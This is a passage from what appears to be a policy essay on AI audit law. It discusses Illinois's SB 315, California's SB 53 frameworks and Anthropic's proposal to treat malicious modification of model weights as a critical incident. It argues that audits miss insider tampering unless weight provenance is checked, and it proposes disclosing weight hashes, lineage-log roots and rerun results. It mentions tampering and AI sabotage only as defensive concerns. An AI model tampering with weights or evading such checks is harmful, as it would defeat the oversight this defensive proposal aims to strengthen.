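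Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but their value against insider tampering will depend on what auditors have to examine. Auditors who check only whether a company follows its own safety framework will learn little about anything the framework leaves out. Anthropic's framework under California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law, covers the protection of weights, the risk of sabotage by AI and the response to incidents. An auditor could approve all of that without checking which data produced the weights.

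Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 classifies maliciously modifying a model's weights as a critical safety incident, but a company can't report tampering it hasn't noticed. The pledges and the accord, as publicly described, don't require companies to look for tampering by checking where their weights came from, and it isn't clear that SB 315 will.

Such a requirement wouldn't have to expose any secrets. For each release, the company could give an outside body the hash of the served weights, the latest root of its lineage log, and the result of any rerun. If a rerun failed, the company would also have to name the people who approved the release anyway.
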